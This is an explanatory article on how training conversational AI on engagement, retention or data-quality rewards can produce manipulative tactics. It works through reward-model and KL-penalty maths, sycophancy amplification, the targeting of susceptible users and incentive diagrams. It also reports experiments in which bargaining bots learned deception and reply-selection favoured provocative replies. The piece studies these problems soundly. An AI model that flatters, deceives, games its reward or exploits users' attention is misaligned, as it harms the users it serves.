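# Engagement-maximising behaviour in conversational AI: how rewards for retention or data quality can teach a system to exploit users' attention

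## What is rewarded, and what counts as exploiting attention

Engagement-maximising behaviour in conversational AI is anything a chatbot does because it keeps people talking, brings them back or gets them to reveal more, whether or not they benefit. Designers sometimes intend this behaviour, but it also appears unintentionally when developers optimise a system for a score and its behaviour shifts towards whatever raises that score.

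A hypothetical AI interviewer runs a survey on working conditions at a university. Its developers score every interview by the amount of usable material in the transcript and keep adjusting the system to raise the scores. After a while, the interviewer starts asking people about their weekend before asking about their department. The weekend is irrelevant to the survey, but people say more after chatting for a minute, so the scores rise.

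The concern is that the process that teaches a system to ask about a user's weekend, which is fairly harmless, would just as readily teach it to flatter, feign sympathy or pressure users to stay when they say goodbye, if those also raised the score. The score is an *outcome reward*, meaning that it depends on a result, such as a further reply or a disclosed fact, regardless of how the system got it or whether the conversation harmed the person. The concern is justified only if the tactic works on people, training produces it, and it leaves people worse off, and each of these needs separate evidence.

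### How a score changes a chatbot

Given some text, a language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and a chatbot samples its reply from them. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) writes π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, calls π the *policy*, and writes R(x, y) for the reward that the reply earns. Training aims to maximise the average reward. The model produces a batch of replies, each reply is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring replies more likely. This cycle repeats, but it does not take into account why a reply scored well. If the score arrives only at the end of an interview, everything in the transcript can share the credit, including a remark about the weekend.

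Having people rate every reply would take too much labour, so developers usually train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which replies people prefer. They show people pairs of replies, record which one each person prefers, and fit the model to those choices. In the usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the chance that someone prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply about an 88% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the chatbot on the predicted scores. A reward model can also predict whether the user will send another message. Either way, the score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what somebody wanted, and the chatbot can raise it without serving that purpose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook,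 treats this as *reward hacking* and connects it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

A company can also shape a chatbot around an outcome without training on it. In an *A/B test*, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. If a team runs twenty such tests in a year and always keeps the version with longer conversations, and some versions happen to be chattier than others, the product will probably become chattier even though no one trained it on conversation length. In a May 2025 account of how it updates ChatGPT, OpenAI described small A/B tests that it judged on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that repeated retraining and tuning might push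 a system towards whatever most increases company profits, even if each model trains only on short-term measures. Selection is less precise than training because it can only choose among versions that somebody has built, but it will keep a profitable change even if nobody intended it.

### Retention on one side, data quality on the other

The measures that developers use fall into two families, and different people want them.

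Companies with consumer products want high engagement and retention because subscriptions and advertising both depend on people coming back. *Engagement metrics* measure how much people use a system, and *retention* is the share of users who return after a stated time. A paper in the proceedings of the Upper Rhine Artificial Intelligence Symposium (2021) divides engagement with a conversational agent into how often someone starts a session, how long the session lasts, and how long the person remains a customer. It describes the aim of "high-engagement" products as keeping the user in conversation for as long as possible.

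Retention is difficult to train on, however. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) at the image-sharing site Pinterest explain that return visits are sparse and delayed, and hard to attribute to particular recommendations. The team therefore looked for behaviour within a session that predicts a return. One of its best candidates was the depth of a "rabbit hole", in which a user opens one image, then a related one, and so on. Users who opened and saved an image on the home feed went on to 7.8 further feed views on average, against 4.45 for those who had only arrived there. After sessions of more than twenty minutes, the median return came about 2.7 hours sooner than after shorter ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are correlations, and keen users would produce them without any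 help from the feed. The team's later A/B tests did find that rewarding such behaviour improved retention, which was Pinterest's aim, but this does not show whether the extra time was worthwhile for users.

The best defence of these metrics, that people mostly return to what they like, is reasonable but incomplete. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites earlier research in which longer conversations did not necessarily mean more satisfied users. Alberts (2024), in *Designing Social Actors*, gives the example of an app that helps people exercise. The app has arguably succeeded when a user joins a gym and deletes it, but engagement metrics count this as a loss and favour features that make people depend on the app.

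*Data-quality rewards* score the amount, detail or truthfulness of what a person says. Survey researchers, pollsters, clinics and employers want these because they need people's answers for their work. Automated interviewing is already practical. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) describes an AI voice interviewer that took members of an opinion panel through 123 questions in about half an hour. But many respondents say very little. *AURA* (Tang and Shang, 2025) began from 96 conversations between an earlier survey chatbot and people at the University of Missouri. The median answer was ten words long, and 28 conversations ended after a single exchange.

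Their remedy was a chatbot that picks its next type of question according to how much each type has improved the answers. It measures an answer by

Q = 0.20 L + 0.20 D + 0.35 E + 0.25 S,

where every term runs from 0 to 1. L is length, with full marks at 29 words. D stands for *self-disclosure*, telling the system personal facts, feelings or opinions, and the program estimates it by counting words such as "I" and "my", with full marks at three. E is the strength of emotional language in either direction. S records whether the answer contains a who or what, a when and a where.

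The formula can score a long, emotional answer above a short, informative one. "The library lift was out of service on Monday" has nine words, no first-person pronoun and almost no emotion, but it contains all three kinds of detail, so it scores about 0.31. A thirty-word complaint about being worn out, with three uses of "I", an emotion score of 0.8 and no fact the university could act on, scores 0.68. Tang and Shang have reasons for each term, since survey methodologists treat length, disclosure and emotion as signs of an engaged respondent. But L and D correlate at 0.86 in their data, which suggests that both mostly measure how much someone talks. Rewarding a system on this scale gives it an incentive to get people talking about themselves.

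Other designs count the facts a system draws out. *RPS* (2026) trains a system to choose among questioning strategies in dialogues such as a lawyer's with a suspect. A language model plays the suspect, so the experimenters know the hidden information, and software compares it with what the suspect reveals in each round. This makes truthfulness easy to score, but it is hard to score in real interviews because the interviewer rarely knows the right answer. *InterviewPlayground* (2026), a test environment for AI interviewers, grades the interviewer's conduct and the participant's experience as well as the participant's answers, so a system that got rich answers by being unpleasant would still lose marks.

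A person who returns to a companion app every evening has given some sign, though an unreliable one, of wanting to use it. But a survey respondent usually talks to the system only once, and a fuller answer mainly benefits whoever commissioned the survey.

### Rapport, persuasion and manipulation

Human interviewers use small talk to build *rapport*, the ease and mutual attention that lets two people talk freely. Some respondents will not discuss anything sensitive without it. Kobori, Nakano and Nakamura (2016), in *Small Talk Improves User Impressions of Interview Dialogue Systems*, added small talk to an interview program because existing systems asked one question after another, and they wanted one that people would be willing to use. Alberts reports that some researchers call for wittier and more personal chatbots, while others advise against small talk altogether. The difference may depend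 on whether the chatbot is meant for company or for service.

Carroll and colleagues distinguish persuasion, coercion and manipulation by awareness and consent. *Persuasion* is influence that a person knows about and meaningfully agrees to. In *coercion*, she knows about the influence but does not agree to it, and it works by leaving her no acceptable alternative. *Manipulation* is less clear-cut, and involves influence that bypasses her judgement. They then sort the many existing definitions of manipulation by four criteria, and the weekend question is hard to classify as rapport or manipulation under any of them.

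A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. For example, a system rewarded for longer answers has an incentive to chat about users' weekends if doing so lengthens the answers that follow. An incentive alone is weak evidence that a system will learn a behaviour, because training may never discover it. A behaviour can also appear without an incentive. A model trained on thousands of human interviews may chat about weekends simply because human interviewers do. Some incentives are welcome. A program that orders maths exercises to improve learning has an incentive to change what pupils believe, which it must do to be useful.

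Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects an objective, a definition that makes no claim about minds. One could test this by retraining the interviewer in a setting where small talk no longer lengthens answers and seeing whether the small talk fades. If it does, the system was making small talk because of its effect, although a system could pass this test without doing anything most people would call planning. Without a requirement of intent, a single random remark during training counts as manipulation, but there is no agreed way to measure intent. Some philosophers hold that a manipulator need only pursue an aim and be reckless about the means. Carroll and colleagues keep designers responsible for what their systems do, intended or not.

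*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour or beliefs. A respondent who is asked "How was your weekend?" can see the question, but does not know that the system asks it because earlier respondents talked more after hearing it. It is unclear whether this is covert enough to count as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness, but they find no general answer to what a person must be unaware of: the decision procedure, the training, or the fact that a system is operating at all. Asking respondents whether they noticed anything is unreliable, because the question itself encourages them to say yes.

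Harm alone doesn't settle what counts as manipulation. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Without the weekend question, the interviewee might have given a shorter interview, abandoned it, or filled in a paper form. Whether the question harmed her depends on which of these we compare it with, and choosing one is a value judgement. Some apparent manipulation also does good, such as making organ donation the default on a form, which increases registrations. Calling all intentional influence manipulative would avoid these problems, but it would also count the maths program as manipulative.

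A workable definition of exploiting attention is influencing people in ways that bypass or take advantage of their judgement, often covertly. Hard cases then depend on context, as they probably should. Suppose an AI interviewer explains that it will chat a little first because people find it easier to talk afterwards, asks about the person's weekend, and moves on after one reply. The question is a courtesy. If an employer's survey bot asks a worker the same question, and she takes it for friendliness and speaks more freely about her manager in answers filed under her name, that is much closer to exploitation. A companion app that asks it at one in the morning, when the user has just said she needs to sleep, is taking up her time to improve its own engagement figures. The question is the same in all three cases, but its purpose, what the person has been told and what she stands to lose are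 different.

Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, argue for judging systems by how they treat a particular person in a particular situation. They draw on Kant's principle that one should treat people as ends and never merely as means. On this view, steering someone like an object is disrespectful in itself, so one can object to it even where nobody can point to damage. Alberts allows that manipulative tactics may be acceptable when a person knowingly signs up to them for her own improvement. The approach is difficult to put into practice because respect for a person is much harder to turn into a training score than the length of her answer.

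### From feeds to conversation

People first raised this worry about social media feeds and other recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show. Carroll and colleagues describe how a recommender that maximises engagement might steer someone into a long video series, which she keeps watching because of the hours she has already spent on it. They also note that platforms have had to push angry posts and clickbait back down their rankings, which is consistent with recommenders having learned that such material draws attention. This evidence is weak because outrage also spreads through human networks, publishers supply what sells, and outsiders can seldom inspect the systems. Several platforms then moved towards longer-term metrics, partly to reduce clickbait. Carroll and colleagues find this ironic, because a system that optimises over weeks can use slower tactics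 that are harder to spot.

A recommender picks from content that other people have made, so a platform can find clickbait and demote it, but a chatbot composes its own words and has no catalogue to search. Designers have long built manipulative features into software by hand, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2026) lists 37 such "dark patterns" that could appear in chatbots, including interaction strategies that maximise data collection. A chatbot could learn some of these patterns through training, without any designer choosing them.

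A chatbot can also adapt to one person. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found, mostly in simulated dialogues, that when a support chatbot consulted its memory of a user, its responses improved and the user's record revealed more. A chatbot can also ask users what holds their attention and use the answer in its next sentence, whereas a feed has to infer it from clicks. MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, an insider's account of the chatbot company Cognea, describes users volunteering secrets and even passwords to automated agents. It also reports that when the company wanted more engagement, use grew from a few seconds to an hour or more a day. This is a recollection, not a controlled comparison, but the agents were far simpler than today's.

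## How a reward for an outcome can favour manipulative tactics

Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI interviewer surveying university staff can open in two ways. If it starts with direct questions, an interview takes 5 minutes and yields 3.6 usable facts on average. If it makes small talk first, the interview takes 12 minutes and yields 4.5. Developers who reward only the number of facts will end up with an interviewer that makes small talk, because the reward doesn't account for the respondent's seven extra minutes.

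If the developers subtract 0.2 facts from the system's score for each minute of the respondent's time, direct questions score 3.6 − 1.0 = 2.6 and small talk scores 4.5 − 2.4 = 2.1, so direct questions now come out ahead. Small talk yields 0.9 more facts but takes seven more minutes, so it loses at any penalty above about 0.13 facts a minute. The right penalty is a value judgement, but leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero. Time is also easier to account for than other harms. Flattery takes seconds, so a penalty per minute would barely affect its score, and there is no agreed penalty for a respondent's regret at having said too much about her manager.

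### Small effects, amplified

A tactic can be worth learning even if it only slightly raises the chance of a reply. If a user of a companion app replies to each of the chatbot's messages with probability p, the expected number of chatbot messages is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p). A tactic that raises p from 0.90 to 0.92 would be hard to notice in any single exchange, but it lengthens the average conversation by a quarter, from 10 messages to 12.5. Another two percentage points would bring the average to 16.7. Real users get tired or have to leave, so p probably falls as a conversation goes on, which would make the effect smaller.

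Training can then make a rare tactic common. Developers often restrain it by subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so that the system maximises

average reward − β × drift,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The usual measure of drift is the *KL divergence*. For each reply, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the reply has become, then average this over the replies that the new model gives. At the optimum, the reward minus β times that logarithm is the same for every reply. Otherwise, shifting a little probability from a reply with a lower total to one with a higher total would still improve the result. Rearranging gives

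π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the original model, π* is the best policy under the penalty, and Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief: the original model is the starting belief and the reward acts as evidence.

Suppose the original model uses a manipulative tactic 1% of the time, the tactic earns one extra point of reward, and β is 0.25. The formula multiplies the tactic's odds by exp(1/0.25), or about 55. Odds of 1 to 99 become roughly 55 to 99, so the chatbot now uses the tactic about 36% of the time. At β = 0.5 it would use the tactic 7% of the time, and at β = 0.1 over 99%. These figures describe the ideal optimum, and actual training may stop well short of it, particularly if the tactic hardly ever appears in a batch. A tactic with a starting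 probability of exactly zero stays at zero, but human writing contains plenty of flattery and guilt-tripping, so a model trained on it is unlikely to start at zero.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to work out when training makes a chatbot more *sycophantic*, meaning more likely to endorse a user's false belief. For a given prompt, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the replies that show it have a higher average value of exp(R/β) than the replies that don't. The exponential gives the most weight to the highest-scoring replies, so a tactic can score lower on average and still become more common. Suppose that nine in ten flattering replies score half a point less than honest ones, and the tenth scores two points more. Flattery then scores a quarter of a point less on average. With a strong penalty, at β = 4, training makes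 flattery slightly rarer, but at β = 1 it becomes more common because the rare high scores get more weight.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the chatbot's answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies and keep the one with the highest score, a procedure called *best-of-N*. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. Optimisation therefore strengthens whichever behaviour the score favours, whether that is sycophancy or honest correction.

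### Picking out susceptible users

Training can favour a harmful tactic that most people dislike if the chatbot can recognise the few users it works on. Suppose a tactic gains one point with 2% of users and loses one point with everybody else. Used on everyone, it loses an average of 0.96 points per user, and training should remove it. But if the chatbot uses the tactic only on the 2%, it gains 0.02 points per user, averaged over all users. That gain is tiny, but no losses offset it.

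The tactic increases the chatbot's expected reward whenever the user is more likely than not to be susceptible, so the chatbot doesn't have to recognise susceptible users perfectly. Since there are 49 other users for every susceptible one, it needs a cue that is more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the others. A single remark is unlikely to be that strong a cue, but several weaker ones could together be enough over a long conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a training experiment with simulated users in which a chatbot learned to single out the 2% who were susceptible.

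The formula for the optimum applies separately to each prompt, which here includes everything the user has said so far, so targeting can be hard to see in averages. Suppose again that the model initially uses a tactic 1% of the time and β is 0.25, and that the chatbot recognises susceptible users perfectly. Training raises the tactic's use to 36% with those users and lowers it to about 0.02% with everyone else. Across all users, its use falls from 1% to about 0.7%. An auditor who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that training had improved the chatbot.

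### Incentives without intent

None of these calculations requires the system to want anything, or to represent anywhere that the weekend question raises its score.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a system's incentives using only its training set-up. The paper represents the set-up as a *causal influence diagram*, which has points for the system's decision, its reward and relevant facts about the world, and arrows from causes to effects. In one example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts affect a user's opinions, and both affect the clicks that the system is rewarded for. Because the arrows lead from the decision through her opinions to the reward, the system may have an *instrumental control incentive* over her opinions. In a diagram for the AI interviewer, the arrows would run from the question, through how at ease the respondent feels, to the facts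 she discloses.

The formal condition, given what the system observes when it decides, is that for every optimal policy

E[U_(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

U is the total reward, and U_(X_d) is what the reward would be if X, say the user's opinion, took the value that some decision d would give it while d had no other effect. The condition is met if changing the user's opinion, and nothing else, would change the reward. This differs from intent, which depends on the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, according to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024).

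If no path in the diagram runs through the user's opinions, the system has no incentive to control them. A path through them shows only that an incentive is possible. Its strength could be anything from negligible to overwhelming, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare strengths. The method also requires the designer to know what causes what, which is difficult for a conversation.

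To remove the incentive to manipulate, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for her actual clicks. The recommender then gets no reward for changing her opinions. This works only if the predictions accurately describe the original user. If the developers fit the model to people whose tastes the recommender has already shifted, that influence affects the reward again through the predictions.

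Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend this to anything a designer considers *delicate*, meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. Their toy example has an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push her into the river. An ordinary agent pushes her in. Farquhar and colleagues instead compute the reward as though she would stay on the path whatever the agent did, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If she falls in by accident, the agent does take the short path, since it only lacks a reason to cause the fall. (Helping her out is not among its options.)

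Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated recommender. With ordinary training, the recommender gradually made predictable users' tastes even more predictable. The new objective slowed this drift with little loss of accuracy. Tastes still changed because the simulated users come to like whatever they see, so even random recommendations have an effect. Removing an incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the side effects of its ordinary behaviour are harmless.

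For the AI interviewer, the developers could score each interview as if the respondent's trust were at the level direct questions would have produced. Small talk would then add nothing to the score, but neither would putting a nervous respondent at ease. Developers must still decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. In their simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' tastes but left the recommender free to win loyalty through good service, whereas in a companion app, the dispute is over loyalty itself. Beyond a single step, developers cannot learn from experiments alone what the reward would have been with trust held fixed, so they need a simulation or further assumptions about how people behave.

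### One reply or a whole conversation

Developers can also change the incentive by changing how much of the interview counts towards each question's score. "How was your weekend?" draws out no facts about a university department, so training will discourage it if developers score each question by the facts in the next answer. The question can get credit for the fuller answers that come later only if they score the whole interview.

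Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that looking further ahead can strengthen or weaken a system's incentive to manipulate users, depending on the tactic. It favours tactics that lose reward at first but gain more later. In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but doing so converts him, and each one after that earns 100. Its total reward is therefore positive from the third step. They prove a more general version for simple cases: if a changed user yields a higher average reward than an unchanged one, a system that looks far enough ahead has an incentive to change the user. Looking further ahead discourages clickbait, which erodes the user's trust and so benefits the system only if it looks no further than the next click.

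Training on single replies therefore removes some tactics, but a chatbot can still learn to agree with the user or to end every message with a question. Single-reply training can also optimise for long-term results. If a reward model predicts whether the user will return tomorrow, each reply is rewarded according to that prediction, even though the algorithm handles one reply at a time. Carroll and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether a system optimises only for the short term.

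Rewarding satisfaction instead of engagement wouldn't necessarily prevent cases like Bob's, because he is satisfied after his conversion. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including ones that rely on a person's initial, current or final preferences. Each one either allows influence the person might not want or is so cautious that the system's best option is often to do nothing. They don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, since people help each other acceptably without a theory of which of a friend's preferences, past, present or future, to satisfy.

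### When use and benefit come apart

People can also use something more than they want to without any change in their preferences. At a party, a guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips may hope the host won't refill it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start from this example and model a platform that tries to make its users happy but judges what they want by what they do.

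In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After every item, the impulsive side takes the next one automatically with some probability m, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*. If it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side keeps benefiting after each item with probability q. Once it has had enough it gains nothing more, but the user cannot leave until an item fails to grip the impulsive side. An item is worth v on average while the benefit lasts, and always costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. This gives

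expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m),

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · m/(1 − m).

Moreishness adds to the length and subtracts from the benefit. With the invented values v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results are:

| Moreishness (m) | Expected items per session | Expected benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

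In the last row, the user can see that a visit would leave her worse off, so she stays away. If a platform raised m step by step, her sessions would get longer until she abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions gives the user exactly zero benefit.

The platform cannot detect this from session length. An average of ten items could come from material with q = 0.9 and no moreishness, which gives the user a benefit of 20, or from material with q = 0.8 and m of about 0.83, which gives her 5. The companion app has the same problem when p rises from 0.90 to 0.92, because users may be enjoying better conversation or finding it harder to stop.

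Use can also diverge from benefit when users have good self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in their model, whenever the most engaging design is worse for the user than the best one, it is either more moreish or it keeps her interested for longer while giving her less per item. As an example of the second case, they mention a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. Similarly, a chatbot could spread a one-message answer over six messages, and even the most disciplined user would have to read all six.

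The model describes a feed of independent items and ignores habit. Unlike a chatbot, the platform in the model can't respond to what a user has just said. The model shows that a developer's good intentions are not enough, but it only describes what could happen and offers no evidence that any chatbot behaves this way.

### Why engagement might still be a fair guide

Users who find a chatbot manipulative can switch to a competitor's, and few people keep using a tool that wastes their time when a better one is free. A company that rewards retention will therefore train its chatbot to stop manipulating them. On this view, engagement looks like a bad target mainly when companies measure it over too short a period. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) gives this argument some theoretical support. In its model of a recommender, optimising for engagement signals can greatly reduce the benefit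 to users. But a policy designed to benefit users achieves nearly the best possible user benefit and engagement, provided that the platform gives enough weight to the future. The policy doesn't measure that benefit directly, and works partly by recommending some risky items that a user might love alongside popular ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement is nearly as good for users as maximising their benefit if no item is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value. Suppose that an item's moreishness, m, never exceeds 0.1, that its value is always within 0.1 of 3, and that the best design for the user keeps her for five items. Their bound then limits her loss to about 1.3, out of a benefit of around 10. Those conditions may well hold for a chatbot that people use to fix spreadsheets.

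Developers also have to compare user signals with the usual alternative, the judgement of paid annotators. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, object that annotators judge isolated replies in an artificial setting, whereas users have their own goals and react when a reply doesn't meet them. They used a language model to sort the messages in over a million ChatGPT conversations, and found that about 27% were renewed attempts in which the user clarified the request or gave other feedback. In a sample of 5,000 users, nearly 85% preferred serious and professional replies, and only 5% preferred casual, friendly and humorous ones. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that expert annotators may not share everyday users' priorities, and report that first-day users who gave a larger share of heart reactions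 were more likely to remain active. A developer who overrides users' choices has to rely on someone else's judgement, and that person may know less about what users need.

This argument is strong where its assumptions hold, but the weakest of them is that the threat of users leaving keeps a chatbot honest. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, users foresee how much time they will waste, but they leave only when the benefit falls below zero. The threat therefore guarantees them no more than their next best option. A good competitor raises that guarantee by increasing W, but a companion chatbot that remembers years of confidences may have no close competitor. People who misjudge their own habits don't have even this guarantee.

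Annoyance removes tactics that people dislike when they meet them, such as nagging, but it does little against flattery, which many people enjoy, or against harm that they cannot see. Williams and colleagues argue that users' ratings mislead because people may approve of a reply before its bad effects appear, and because they don't observe everything that the chatbot does. Taking later effects into account helps with the first problem only if the damage eventually lowers the score. A user who becomes lonelier and therefore talks to the chatbot more would raise the score instead.

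Users and annotators are probably good at judging different things. A user knows better than any annotator whether a reply did what she wanted. But if she holds a mistaken belief, an annotator who doesn't share it has less reason to reward a chatbot for endorsing it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the people who write the prompts also rate the replies, though they haven't tested this.

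Much depends on which user signal the developers choose. In the data of Jin and colleagues, about 83% of users' messages after the fifth turn were further attempts at a request, with feedback. A developer who counted long conversations as successes would often be rewarding the chatbot for failing to understand, but could learn what had gone wrong by reading the messages. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms also ask people how they feel about the time they have just spent, and check whether satisfaction rises or falls as sessions get longer. Platforms can track the number of active users as well as session length, since longer sessions among fewer people suggest moreishness. They can also suggest a break. Users who still want to be there will carry on, and if many leave at once, something other than benefit was keeping them.

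This protection is very weak when an AI interviewer meets each respondent only once. A respondent who feels manipulated during the interview can abandon it, and the system loses the facts she would have given. If she feels manipulated only afterwards, the system has already received the reward.

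## Research experiments that trained chatbots on people's reactions

A reward can favour a tactic that a system never learns in training, so the only way to find out whether it will is to run the training. Researchers have run such experiments since at least 2017, with rewards ranging from points in a bargaining game to laughter, replies and ratings. Most of the experiments used models far weaker than today's, and those with the most harmful results used simulated users.

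### Bargaining for points

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, built a program that bargains in English over books, hats and balls. Two players see the same items, and each has private values for them that add up to 10 points. They exchange messages until they agree on a split, and if they fail to agree, both score nothing. The program first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. This version was fluent but gave in too easily, so Lewis and colleagues had it play against a fixed copy of itself, rewarding it for the points it scored. They also had it plan each turn by drafting ten messages, simulating five ways the conversation might end after each, and sending the message with the best average score.

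The program sometimes showed interest in items that were worth nothing to it and then gave them up as a concession. In one game, only the two hats had value to it. It asked for everything except the ball, and when the human refused, it offered to take the hats and leave the rest, including four books. The human agreed, and the program scored the full 10 points. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and Lewis and colleagues describe it as deception that the program learned by pursuing its goal. They report "numerous cases" but don't give a rate. Their example also comes from the version that planned ahead, so training on the reward may not have been the only cause. Human hagglers also ask for more than they want, although Lewis and colleagues say the people in their data were generally honest.

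The program also picked up habits that worked better on the frozen copy than on people, such as repeating the same demand in new words. It reached a deal with the copy 94% of the time but with people only 57% of the time, while the version that only imitated reached a deal with people 77% of the time. Many people preferred to walk away with nothing. Counting failed negotiations, the program averaged 4.6 points against people, no better than the imitator's 4.7, while its human partners averaged 4.2, down from 5.8 with the imitator. Tougher bargaining didn't raise the program's score because the program had trained against a partner that put up with more than people do.

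### Laughter, good cheer and length

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used people's reactions as the reward in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They put more than 40 chatbots online, collected 14,232 exchanges and scored them for signs of enjoyment: how positive the user's words were, how much the user typed, how long the conversation lasted and how often the user typed "ha". They also rewarded the chatbots for asking questions, which is part of listening well. The chatbots trained only on these stored conversations, so they could not try something new and see how people reacted.

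Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, a chatbot exploited the reward for questions. It asked one every turn and filled each message to the maximum length with near-nonsense such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the chatbots kept to plausible English and became more cheerful, polite and supportive, presumably because such replies had drawn positive reactions in the data. This warmth could have little to do with what the user had said. One chatbot answered "hey, what's up?" by saying that it was glad to see the user and happy that the user was not alone.

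Jaques and colleagues then trained a separate chatbot on each reward and asked people to rate the chatbots on five seven-point scales, for a maximum score of 35. The chatbot rewarded for users' positive words scored highest, at 15.4. Those rewarded for asking questions scored 14.7, for drawing out more words 13.7, for longer conversations 13.6 and for laughter 13.0. The margins of error were around 1.5 to 2 points, so the ranking below first place is uncertain.

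The group repeated the work with over 45,000 exchanges and 80 new raters in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020). This time, they first checked which signals were higher for replies that users had upvoted. Conversation length was not higher for those replies, so they dropped it as a reward. The trained chatbots drew more positive words and more laughter from people than the original model, but people rated them lower. The best chatbot trained on the combined rewards had a total rating of 12.2, against 16.0 for the original. The trained chatbots also repeated themselves more, perhaps because they had settled on a narrow range of conversations that had scored well. Among the chatbots trained on a single reward, the one rewarded for sounding positive drew the best reactions from users but got the lowest total rating.

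In this experiment, people's reactions improved but their opinion of the chatbot got worse. This would be expected from training on a proxy, but it isn't evidence of manipulation. The models struggled to hold a conversation and probably got low ratings because they were clumsy.

### What gets a reply

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, had a more capable chatbot and much more data. They used 3.1 million messages that users had sent to BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had released to the public. They trained a second model to predict how a user would respond to a candidate reply, given the conversation so far. One version predicted whether the user would answer at all, and others predicted whether the answer would be long, positive or joyful. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidates, and the researchers kept the one with the most favourable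 prediction. This best-of-N procedure leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. Another language model, GPT-3.5, labelled the selected replies, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

| What the researchers selected for | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 17.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Any answer from the user | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
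| An answer of at least 20 words | 17.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| An answer of at least 5 words | 19.0% | 9.5% | 13.0% |
| A positive answer of at least 5 words | 9.5% | 6.0% | 11.0% |
| A joyful answer of at least 5 words | 8.5% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

Selecting replies that were likely to get any answer from the user made controversial and unfriendly replies more common, while selecting for joy in the user's answer halved the controversial ones. Pang and colleagues suggest that provocation may prompt a user to send one more message, but they didn't test this, since no user received the selected replies.

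The differences are also less certain than they look in the table. The percentages move in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 replies per row. If so, the rise in unfriendliness from 9% to 12.5% is a difference of seven replies and could easily be due to chance. The rise in controversial replies is more convincing, and the fall under the joy signal is the most convincing of the three.

Some of the signals also favoured off-topic questions similar to the weekend question. Off-topic replies that asked for information rose from 3% to 8% when the researchers selected for answers of at least five words, and by the same amount when they selected for joy. Pang and colleagues think slightly irrelevant questions may keep a user engaged.

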